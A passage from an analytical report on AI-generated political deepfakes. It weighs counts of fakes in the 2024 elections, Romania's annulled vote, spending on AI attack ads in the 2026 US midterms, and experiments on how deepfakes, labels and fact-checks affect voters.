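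The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* had reported an interim count of 45 items involving AI out of 672, or 7%. Most of the 45 were invented pictures of Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris. Allowing for rounding, the two counts imply that only 7 to 16 (3% to 6%) of the 269 items added later involved AI. The database therefore shows no surge of AI fakes as the vote approached, when specialists had most expected one.

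Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published a still lower figure. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) reports that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the election periods in the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, Brazil and several other places.

The numerator of this fraction contains only AI items about politics and society, while the denominator, as Clegg words it, is all misinformation that fact-checkers rated, which would include miracle cures and celebrity hoaxes. If a quarter of the rated items were political, AI's share of political misinformation could be nearly 4%, not far from the News Literacy Project's 6%. Meta also has an interest in a low number, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

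Clegg also reports that in the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates. This suggests plenty of demand, though most of the requests probably came from idle curiosity. Many of the people refused could have gone to another company's tool.

Both shares are based on the number of items, not how many people saw each one. A picture that fifty million people saw and a rumour that reached five thousand each add one to the total. AI could therefore account for 6% of the falsehoods but far more or far less than 6% of the times voters saw one.

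### What voters remembered seeing

*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024, about a month before the general election. The survey asked about six political deepfakes that had circulated widely, including a recording of the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, swearing at his staff and a picture of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, pouring a bad pint of beer.

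Memory is unreliable, so the researchers also asked about five fakes they had invented, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had encountered a given fake that had actually circulated, and 3.5% said the same of an invented one. Subtracting the false memories leaves about 5.7%, so without the invented items the estimate of exposure would have been too high by more than half.

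Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn't*, reports that about 6% of respondents recalled being exposed to political deepfakes. That figure is the average for a single fake (5.7%), not the share who had seen at least one of the six. That share could be as low as about 6%, if the same people saw them all, or as high as 34%, if each fake had a separate audience.

The average for a single fake is more useful for forecasting because it measures reach, which the earlier worked example assumed to be 10% of voters. In that example, the fake moved the margin by 0.3 points. With a reach of 5.7% and everything else unchanged, the shift falls to 0.17 points. Even that is probably too high for a typical fake, because these six were among the best known in the country, and some respondents may have come across them only in news reports that called them fake.

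The survey also missed some exposure to deepfakes, because people who took a fake for a genuine recording and forgot it would not report it, and because the fieldwork ended before most of the campaign. Far more respondents worried about deepfakes than reported encountering one, with 87.4% concerned that deepfakes could affect election results.

### Sampling the platforms

Two newer studies collected posts from social media, and their designs are nearly opposite. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) gathered deepfakes about the 2024 US presidential election that other people had already identified. They found them through an academic database of political deepfakes, fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and Google Alerts for the word "deepfake". They used no detector. They dropped 183 of the 414 items they found, mostly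 because the items were from outside the period from May to December 2024 or were no longer online. The remaining 231 were 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips.

Almost two-thirds of the collection, 149 items, dates from the six days between 14 and 20 August. The researchers conclude that deepfakes tend to cluster shortly before major political events, in this case the Democratic National Convention. They recorded no deepfake aimed at one party alone in the week before election day.

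That conclusion is shaky. The strongest correlation between events and deepfakes was 0.21, at four days before an event, and a single week dominates the data. The paper also gives 21 August as the start of the convention, which opened on 19 August, so two of the six days fell during the event. The trigger seems at least as likely to have been an image generator that Elon Musk's company xAI released on X in mid-August 2024. It had few restrictions on depicting politicians, and journalists wrote many articles about the results. A collection built from fact-checks and news alerts would show a burst of deepfakes that week whether people had made more of them or reporters had paid more attention.

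Finding deepfakes through news coverage also inflates their apparent audience. Deepfakes that appeared outside the weeks before major events averaged 1.5 million views, and those dated 21 July, the day Biden left the race, averaged 79.9 million. Fact-checkers and journalists mostly notice fakes that have already spread, so the average reach of the cases on any of the lists above is a poor guide to how far the next fake will spread.

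*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* avoids this problem by starting from the posts. Its researchers gathered 187,778 image posts about the election from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the vote, and ran a detector that flagged 5.9% of them as deepfakes. About half of those were harmless or unrelated to politics, and some were only logo edits or overlays. On X, all deepfakes together received 0.5% of views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. Realistic fabricated images were rarer but drew more views than most other political categories.

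The researchers tested the detector on 1,220 images from the same platforms that they had checked by hand. It correctly passed 99.2% of the real images and caught 77.9% of the fakes. From this they infer that 5.9% is an underestimate. The two error rates allow a correction:

flagged share = 0.779 × true share + 0.008 × (1 − true share)

| | Flagged as deepfakes (%) | Implied true share (%) | Flagged images that are genuine (%) |
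|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7.9 | 9.2 | 9 |
| Reddit | 3.3 | 3.2 | 23 |
| Bluesky | 2.2 | 1.8 | 36 |
| All three | 5.9 | 6.6 | 13 |

The inference holds for the whole sample and for X. But on Bluesky the detector probably overcounts deepfakes, because nearly all the images there are genuine and even a 0.8% error rate produces many false alarms. With the detector's error rates, the flagged share is too high whenever fewer than about 3.5% of the images are fake. This problem will be worse for anyone who uses a detector to look for something rare, such as fake videos of one candidate. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because it is based on about eight mistakes in the test.

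Even at 0.1% of views, harmful deepfakes could have reached a much larger share of users. If the average X user saw 200 election images that week, 0.1% would be 0.2 harmful deepfakes per user, so at most one user in five saw one. The actual proportion was probably much lower, because the accounts that post such images have small and overlapping audiences. The study cannot show how many users saw one. It also covered only images, so it would have missed cloned voices and fake video news bulletins, the formats that caused most alarm in Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland.

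### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the most dramatic case of an AI-affected election, since a court there cancelled a presidential vote and named artificial intelligence among its reasons. However, it may not count as a case of AI impersonation.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later the president declassified intelligence notes that alleged manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). On 6 December the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election. The run-off was due two days later, and Romanians abroad had already begun voting in it.

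*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) and *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025) both set out the Romanian court's grounds for the annulment. The court found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion through social media algorithms. His campaign material lacked the markings that Romanian law requires on election advertising, which misled voters about what they were watching. He had declared zero campaign spending, which the intelligence notes contradicted. The court also held that his non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" had put the other candidates at a disadvantage.

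Neither account of the ruling mentions a cloned voice, a fabricated video or a message sent in another person's name. The court referred to AI as a means of promoting a candidate and did not describe anything that AI had made, so AI impersonation was not among its grounds. Covert promotion by networks of accounts is not impersonation, though it may deceive voters about a candidate's popularity.

The judges' finding that illegal conduct had distorted the vote is also a legal conclusion, and they did not estimate how many votes it had moved. Two European bodies later dealt with the case without testing the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint about his right to free elections because the article he relied on protects elections to a legislature, and the Romanian presidency is not a legislature. The Venice Commission's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025),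 from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, addresses when courts may cancel elections in general and does not assess the facts of the Romanian case.

A forecast question about whether a court would annul a national election and cite AI would have resolved as "yes" in December 2024, but it would have resolved as "no" if it had specified AI impersonation.

### What a low count can rule out

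Counting is a good way to test the prediction that AI fakes would flood elections, and the counts for 2024 and early 2025 largely contradict it. But the agreement between the counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the News Literacy Project, Meta, and Postiglione and colleagues all relied on fact-checkers, so anything fact-checkers overlooked is missing from all three. The Canadian sample and the UK survey are better corroboration because they found modest numbers by other methods.

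All the inventories cover private messages poorly, though such messages helped spread the Slovak recording. Clegg describes a WhatsApp tipline that Meta and a group of partners ran in India, to which people could send suspicious recordings for analysis, but a tipline catches only fakes somebody already doubts. Telephone calls leave even less trace on social media. The New Hampshire robocall became known because recipients complained and reporters covered it.

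Coverage is also most limited in local and regional elections, where a fake could most easily change the winner. Stockwell points out that fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch these contests, and that voters may be more open-minded about the candidates.

None of these counts measured the effect of fakes on votes. Stockwell writes that his centre found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact on results in 2024, which leaves open the possibility of an impact it did not detect. Clegg concludes from the low volume on Meta's platforms that any impact was modest, but volume alone cannot show this, since one fake with a large audience could matter more than a thousand that nobody saw.

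How far an unsuccessful search should lower the probability of an effect depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would have found a real effect, the probability after finding nothing is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a fake moved a national election by ten points. A shift that large would be hard to miss, so *d* might be 80%, and a search that finds nothing would lower the probability to about 2%. For a shift of 0.3 points, *d* might be 2%, and the same result would lower the probability only to 9.8%. The searches of 2024 are therefore fair evidence against enormous effects in closely watched national elections, but almost no evidence about small ones.

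## AI-generated attack ads in the 2026 United States midterms

Most of the fakes counted in 2024 and 2025 had limited reach because they spread only as far as social media users shared them. In the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns and their allies paid to show AI-made likenesses of their opponents to mass audiences on television, streaming services and websites, so reach depended on how much they spent.

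### Spending, sponsors and labels

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began counting AI ads during the campaign. By late May it had identified 33 ads, with spending of at least $19.7 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September it had identified 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the count was 220 ads and $137 million, according to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). The final total was $187 million, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

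AI ads are a small part of American political advertising, at about 1.6% of the $11.6 billion in spending projected for the whole 2026 cycle. TV Technology's *2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend* reports the projection, which comes from the tracking firm AdImpact.

Deck calls the total more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That ratio is sensitive to missed spending because the estimate for 2024 is only $50,000, according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. A single overlooked purchase of $500,000 in 2024 would cut the ratio to about 340. The growth is real, but its size is too uncertain to extrapolate from.

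Republicans paid for most of the ads. In September, Republican candidates and groups accounted for 80% of the ads and 83% of the spending, and Democratic sponsors for 11% and 14%. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos 2026) still gives a Republican share of about 80% for mid-October, whereas Deck gives 90% of ads for the whole campaign. Raising the Republican share from 80% of 220 ads to 90% would have taken another 220 ads in three weeks, all Republican, so the two figures probably use different definitions.

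In September, the Wesleyan Media Project found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads, which made up 78% of the spending. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports more than 70% in October. The true unlabelled share is probably higher, because the project found AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers. It also used news reports, AdImpact's records and its own coders' judgement, but it still misses unlabelled ads that nobody recognised as AI, and it describes its totals as undercounts.

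No federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political ads. Solender counts four states that prohibit certain deepfakes in such ads and 27 more that require some disclosure. These laws may not restrain campaigns much. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors on text and images from candidates' websites, X accounts and emails for *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, drawing the candidates from a list of 12,977 who ran between 2023 and 2025. Candidates in states with such laws did not produce measurably less AI content overall, though they may have used modestly less in federal races. However, the laws mostly cover only "materially deceptive" material, and the study did not include television ads or the outside groups that paid for many of them in 2026. Disclosure labels may also have little effect on viewers, since voters typically don't notice disclaimers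 in ads, according to Scott Brennen, a researcher interviewed by Jackson (2026) for NPR News.

### Likenesses of opponents and other AI imagery

The $187 million covers every ad that the trackers identified as made or enhanced with AI, whether or not it shows an opponent. Amos describes ads that show Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator. These ads flatter their sponsors and impersonate nobody else. The total therefore understates AI advertising but may overstate AI impersonation, and the published figures do not separate impersonation from other uses of AI.

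Solender's survey of the main races gives an idea of the mixture.

| Race and sponsor | What the AI footage shows | AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Senate, Senate Leadership Fund | Democrat Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments | None (state law requires none) |
| Michigan Senate, Front Line Action | Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken |
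| Pennsylvania governor, Stacy Garrity | Democrat Josh Shapiro talking about taxes, abortion and data centres | The fake Shapiro mentions that AI made the ad |
| New York governor, Bruce Blakeman | Democrat Kathy Hochul at an upscale dinner | On-screen text says "We asked AI" |
| New York governor, Bruce Blakeman | The Tooth Fairy running out of cash | Not reported |

Even the ads that show an opponent vary in how deceptive they are. Few viewers probably believed that El-Sayed owns such a game, so that ad works more like a cartoon. The Ossoff ads are closer to strict impersonation, because a senator might well sit in a make-up chair. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'* (Shuham, 2026) describes a Republican group's ad in Ohio that showed an AI-generated Sherrod Brown stabbing at a half-eaten cake after a party. A viewer could mistake that footage for real without being misled about Brown's policies.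 An estimate of how "AI ads" affected the vote would average over all these kinds of ads.

### The Texas Senate race

James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator, ran against Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes the first attack ads. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign organisation for the Senate, published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read aloud posts from his X account. Talarico had written the posts, but the footage was fake.

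In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI ads over several days. One put Talarico in a dress and had him sing about "changing the gender of all your offspring" to the tune of a song from *The Sound of Music*. He had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another showed him unrolling a welcome mat at the border for a crowd of armed men. It left out the second half of his remark, that the border should also have "a lock on the door". Paxton had used the same truncated quotation without AI.

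Paxton's campaign then released an ad in which a fake Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon and recites a parody of Genesis with a non-binary God. On 9 September, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) discussed a Paxton deepfake of Talarico. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the ban did not cover an ad released at that time. Neither Tuquero nor Solender mentions an AI label on any of these ads.

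According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026), advertisers spent more than $112 million on the race between 8 and 27 September, and outside groups paid for 82.5% of that. Paxton spent almost nothing apart from about $800,000 in coordination with his party. Airtime bought by his campaign can therefore explain little of the Bible ad's audience, at least in those weeks. The ad must have reached voters mainly through social media, news coverage, other groups' spending and, later, Talarico himself.

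Talarico answered the ads on air. In one spot he walked through a warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks, denied them one by one and said that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough" without AI. Another, about data centres, carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." Shuham describes this as a wider Democratic strategy of presenting the ads as proof that Republicans could not be trusted. A drawback of the warehouse spot was that it used airtime to repeat the accusations. Any estimate of the AI ads' effect has to include the reply, because Talarico would otherwise have spent that money on something else.

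Some Republican operatives told Axios in the spring that deepfakes risked a backlash (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Talarico's later victory might seem to prove them right.

### What the sponsors' defeats can show

Paxton, Hilton and Pratt all lost, but so did many Republicans who made no deepfakes. Republicans won the national House vote by about 2.6 points in 2024, and Democrats led it by about 14 in 2026, a swing of nearly 17 points. Republican Ted Cruz won Texas's other Senate seat by about 8.5 points in 2024, so if Texas had moved with the country, a Democrat would have won there by about 8 points in 2026. The national swing is therefore enough to explain Talarico's victory without the AI ads. Paxton could still have lost even if the ads had gained him two points, which would be a remarkable success for any advertising campaign.

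Sponsors also choose where to advertise. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, said in late October that the money was moving "into redder territory", where Republicans had not expected to need it. The project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that spending in Kansas rose from $12 million to $34 million within a month. Suppose a party buys AI ads in races its candidates would otherwise lose by 4 points, the ads gain them 1 point, and its candidates win the other races by 10. An observer who compares the 3-point losses with the 10-point wins may conclude that the ads reduced the party's margin by 13 points.

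The same reasoning fails when losing candidates blame a fake for their defeat. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who said a deepfake ad was one reason he lost. He could not have known how many votes he would have received without it.

Nobody knows how conventional ads would have done in place of the AI-generated ones. Without AI, the sponsors would mostly have bought the same airtime for attacks with actors, old photographs and ominous music. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers preferred ads made by people, but preference is a poor guide to persuasion, since a viewer can dislike an attack and still remember it. AI can also help indirectly. Republicans told Axios that the ads were cheaper and easier to make, and the savings can buy more airtime.

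Some sponsors may not have been seeking votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, based on Pratt's campaign, that such videos are mostly meant to spread among online influencers who already like the candidate. This can raise money and build a national profile without winning a mayoral race, so an ad can achieve its sponsor's aim without detectably affecting the vote.

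### What $187 million might have moved

Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for ordinary television ads, about half a point of margin for 22 extra viewings, gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Assuming that AI attack ads work as well as those did, and that the effect is proportional to the number of viewings:

change in margin (points) = (spending ÷ cost per viewing ÷ number of adults) × 0.5 ÷ 22

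The cost per viewing varies widely. At an illustrative 3 cents, $187 million buys 6.2 billion viewings, or about 23 for each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States. If every ad had helped the same party, the national margin would have moved by about 0.5 points. Subtracting the effect of the Democrats' own AI ads leaves about 0.4 points. The net effect is about 0.6 points at 2 cents per viewing and 0.2 points at 5 cents. These effects are small compared with a 17-point swing or the 5-point miss in the final national House polls.

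The effect could have been larger in a heavily targeted state, because the sponsors did not spread their money evenly. It could also have been larger because these were not presidential races. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) analysed contests from 2000 to 2018 and found that ads had much larger effects in elections for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates. The table applies the formula to a state with 23 million adults, about as many as Texas has. Its last column assumes that each ad has three times the presidential effect.

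| Spending on AI ads | Viewings per adult | Change in margin, presidential rate (points) | Change in margin, three times that rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $20 million | 29 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| $50 million | 72 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The bottom row is an extreme case because it would require more than a quarter of the national total, and the seventieth viewing of an attack surely has less effect than the seventh. The middle row is more plausible for Texas, where Republican-leaning advertisers spent about $130 million on all kinds of ads in the four weeks to 25 October alone. All the rows overstate the effect of ads shown long before the vote, since the effect of television ads fades quickly.

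The recorded online audiences add little to the estimated effect. The Citizens for Sanity ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June, according to Meta ad library figures that Tuquero cites. That is 0.06 impressions per Texan adult, even if nobody outside the state saw the ads. Ten million views, all by Texans, would move the margin by about 0.01 points. The formula could understate the effect of an ad that people talk about, but the true effect of those ten million views would have to be a hundred times the estimate to move the margin by one point.

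The table shows the total effect of the ads, and the effect of using AI to make them is smaller. At the presidential rate, if a deepfake is 20% more persuasive than a conventional attack ad, spending $20 million on deepfakes moves the margin by 0.13 points more than spending the same amount on conventional ads. If viewers find the deepfake off-putting and it is 20% less persuasive, the sponsor loses 0.13 points compared with using conventional ads.

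Comparing one state's result with its final polls could not detect any of these effects. The 2024 polls missed the margin by an average of 3.3 points, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 12 points, more than twice the largest figure in the table.

### Designs that could measure the effect

Comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets (groups of counties that the same stations serve), as Spenkuch and Toniatti did, is the most promising design for elections that have already happened. A researcher could combine the Wesleyan Media Project's list of AI ads with records of when and where they aired, and then estimate, for pairs of neighbouring counties in the same state:

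difference in change of margin = *b* × difference in AI-ad viewings + *c* × difference in conventional-ad viewings + noise

Here *b* is the effect of one AI ad and *c* that of one conventional ad, so *b* − *c* is what AI adds.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and the counties in each pair differ by 22 viewings of AI ads, detecting a half-point effect takes about 500 pairs. If AI ads have three times the presidential effect, 56 pairs are enough. But the same sponsors tend to air both kinds of ad in the same places, which makes *b* hard to separate from *c*. If the two kinds of exposure have a correlation of 0.9, the numbers rise to about 2,600 and 300 pairs. The United States has only about 3,100 counties, and most are far from any contested Senate race with heavy AI advertising.

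The 2026 data might be enough to detect the total effect of the AI ads if it was at the upper end of the plausible range, but not the extra effect of AI. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between 22 AI ads and 22 conventional ones would take more than 12,000 pairs, even without the correlation. Errors in the list make the difference harder to detect, because every unrecognised AI ad counts as a conventional one and makes the two kinds look more alike. The design also works poorly for ads on X or Facebook, whose audiences are not confined to a single television market.

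Randomised tests can isolate the effect of AI more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to watch an AI attack ad, a conventional ad with the same script, or something unrelated, and then ask how they will vote. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomised experiments on ordinary ads with about 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero even in a study of that size.

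A new test would have to be larger. Detecting a 0.7-point effect in an even race takes about 80,000 people in each group, and detecting a difference half as large between the AI version and the conventional one takes 320,000. Asking people before they watch how they plan to vote would reduce these numbers to 8,000 and 32,000 if their answers account for 90% of the variation.

Campaigns already run tests on this scale for their own use. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed an archive of 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which more than 500,000 people rated or responded to 617 ads. A similar archive for 2026 that identified the AI-generated ads could show whether those ads were more persuasive than conventional ones. But it would measure only the immediate responses of people who watched an ad to the end, without seeing a reply from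 the target or a news story calling the ad a fake.

A field experiment would measure the effect of an ad together with the effects of the replies and news coverage it prompts. In the Texas experiment by Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, the governor's campaign let researchers choose at random when its ads would start in each television market and how many would run, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. A sponsor could air the AI version of an attack in a random half of the markets and a conventional version in the rest. Texas has only about 20 markets, so one experiment there would detect only a large difference, and researchers would have to repeat it in many states to detect a smaller one. The sponsor would also have to agree to run the ad it believes is weaker in half of the state.

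## Experiments on people who are shown a political fake

A randomised experiment shows a fake to some people and not to others, which provides the counterfactual that an election lacks. Most of these experiments find that a political deepfake modestly harms the person it depicts. The results differ on how much of that harm is due to AI and whether a warning or correction repairs it.

### Deception and dislike in the early experiments

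In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University published one of the earliest experiments. They showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele, using an AI copy of Barack Obama's face, crudely insults Donald Trump. Two versions, of 4 and 26 seconds, left out the ending, which reveals that the video is fake. The comparison group saw the full video. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever used that insult against Trump.

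About 15% of those who saw the shortest cut said yes, as did 16% after the 26-second cut and 17% after the full video. The deceptive cuts therefore fooled no more people than the full video, which revealed the fake. But they left more people unsure, with 35% and 37% answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% after the full video. Every participant saw a video, so the experiment can't show how many people would have given these answers without one.

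Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that the added uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media, but the effect is very small, at 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The deceptive cuts raised the share of uncertain people by 8.5 percentage points, and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on trust. The study also randomized only who saw a deceptive cut, not who felt uncertain afterwards, so something else about the uncertain people may explain their lower trust.

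Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, measured how much a deepfake lowered viewers' ratings of the politician it showed. They made a five-second deepfake of a leading Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion. About half of the 278 participants saw the fake, and the rest saw the genuine clip it was made from. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the fake rated him 4.31 and those who saw the genuine clip rated him 4.62, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings of his party did not clearly differ.

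The fake lowered his ratings almost entirely among people who had not voted for his party in the past five years. They rated him 4.12 after the fake and 4.54 after the real clip. The party's own voters, whose support a fake would have to erode, rated him 4.89 and 4.95. But the sample included only 60 of these voters, so the experiment would usually have missed an effect smaller than about 0.7 points among them.

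Dobber and colleagues also tested whether aiming a deepfake at a susceptible group strengthens its effect. They found no clear effect among Christians in general, the intended targets. Devout Christians who had voted for the party rated the politician 0.7 points lower after seeing the fake, but that comparison involves 24 people and is significant only with a one-sided test, so it justifies little more than running a larger experiment.

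### What AI adds to a false story

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether a deepfake deceives more people than the same lie in another format. They worked with a professional impersonator to invent scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren, which they placed among real stories in a simulated news feed. Some participants saw a scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text item or an obvious skit. Others saw a real attack ad or no fake at all. The experiment ran in autumn 2020 on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%.

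The evidence on feelings toward Warren is less clear. According to Nieman Lab's coverage of an earlier version of the paper, the video lowered her rating by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with no fake, and by 2.9 points more than the text did. The difference between video and text fell just short of statistical significance. Its standard error was about 1.6 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 4.5 points, as large as the video's entire effect. The experiment is good evidence that video is no more believable than text, but it could easily have missed a real difference in how much the two formats lowered Warren's rating.

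In one experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced participants' intention to vote for him, while text-only fakes did not. Cheapfake videos did as much harm as deepfakes, so a campaign could have done the same damage without AI. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found that making disinformation audiovisual did not make it more credible.

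The quality of a fake may matter more than its format. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment with two invented stories about Irish politicians. After reading about the event, 6% of participants falsely remembered it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a deepfake made by a paid service. The effect on political attitudes was modest for one story and absent for the other, which suggests that a false memory does not necessarily change a person's opinion.

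Sound and pictures can also help people detect a fake. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2,215 people told real speeches from invented ones more accurately with audio and video than from a transcript. But fakes voiced by the best software of the time were harder to detect than fakes voiced by an actor, so audio and video probably help less now.

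The content of a fake limits its effect too. When Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out deepfakes, 89% spotted one of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% spotted one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. A fake that viewers easily believe may give them little reason to change their vote. But a fake may do harm even if people doubt it. In an experiment with 1,187 people in the US and the Netherlands, participants found implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat less credible than a plausible one, but the implausible fakes did more damage to his standing. The exposure chain counts only believers, so it would leave out that damage.

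### The Utah Valley University study

In June 2026 a Utah study, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), attracted attention for its finding that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as real media". The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing-assistance measure, showed each of them one real or AI-generated video arguing for or against it, and asked again. The average change in opinion did not differ significantly between the real and AI-generated videos.

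The study can't show that either kind of video persuaded anyone, because it had no group without a video. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so some answers would have changed even without a video. The researchers also ignored the direction of each change. If a video moves half its viewers one point towards "yes" and the other half one point towards "no", its net effect is zero, but their measure gives an average change of one point. And with about 316 people in each group, the study would usually have missed a difference between the effects of real and fake videos if it was smaller than 0.22 standard deviations, which is more than two-thirds of the effect that Dobber and colleagues found.

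Of the people who saw an AI-generated video, 58.7% thought it was real and 16.4% identified it as a deepfake. Across real and AI-generated videos together, 19.3% of participants guessed "deepfake", so they were slightly more suspicious of the real videos. If the groups were of equal size, about 22% of those who saw a real video called it fake.

Participants who described themselves as extremely familiar with deepfakes judged no better than those who were not familiar at all. Training may still help, since feeling familiar with deepfakes is different from having practised spotting them. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved how well people recognised political deepfakes.

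None of these experiments used an ad from the 2026 campaign. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) discusses the Utah study alongside the deepfakes of James Talarico, but the study's participants did not see those deepfakes. The closest test of AI advertising is a study of brand ads that Greenwood describes. In it, 3,000 consumers judged ten ads made by people and ten made with AI, and the AI ads were about 14% weaker on short-term effectiveness. The AI ads did best when the message was direct, with a clear problem and solution. Attack ads are often direct, so the 14% gap may not apply to them.

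### Warnings, labels and fact-checks

A label can change what people think of an item without changing how it affects their opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Labelling the article as AI-generated made readers consider it less accurate but had limited other effects.

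*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether an AI label makes a chatbot less persuasive. People who talked to a chatbot about a policy became more supportive of it, by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, and the researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. A label might do more against an impersonation, because a fake recording is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake, whereas an honest argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

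Labels can also backfire. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media under EU law, summarises research in which labels reduced belief in true claims made with AI and increased belief in misleading AI content that carried no label. Most AI advertising in the 2026 midterms was unlabelled, and such ads could become more convincing if viewers learn to expect labels.

Unlike a label, a fact-check tells people that the event did not happen, and there is better evidence that it works. In the experiment with 2,085 participants, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade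 political reputations*, the fakes reduced support for the targeted politicians, and standard fact-checks did not undo all of the damage. Both experiments probably overstate the effect of fact-checks in one respect, because the researchers could make sure that the correction reached people who had seen the fake.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help a politician caught in a real scandal, by making it easier to call the evidence fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the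 story was fabricated, which either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. The outcome measure combined participants' willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table gives the gain in support relative to no response, in standard deviations.

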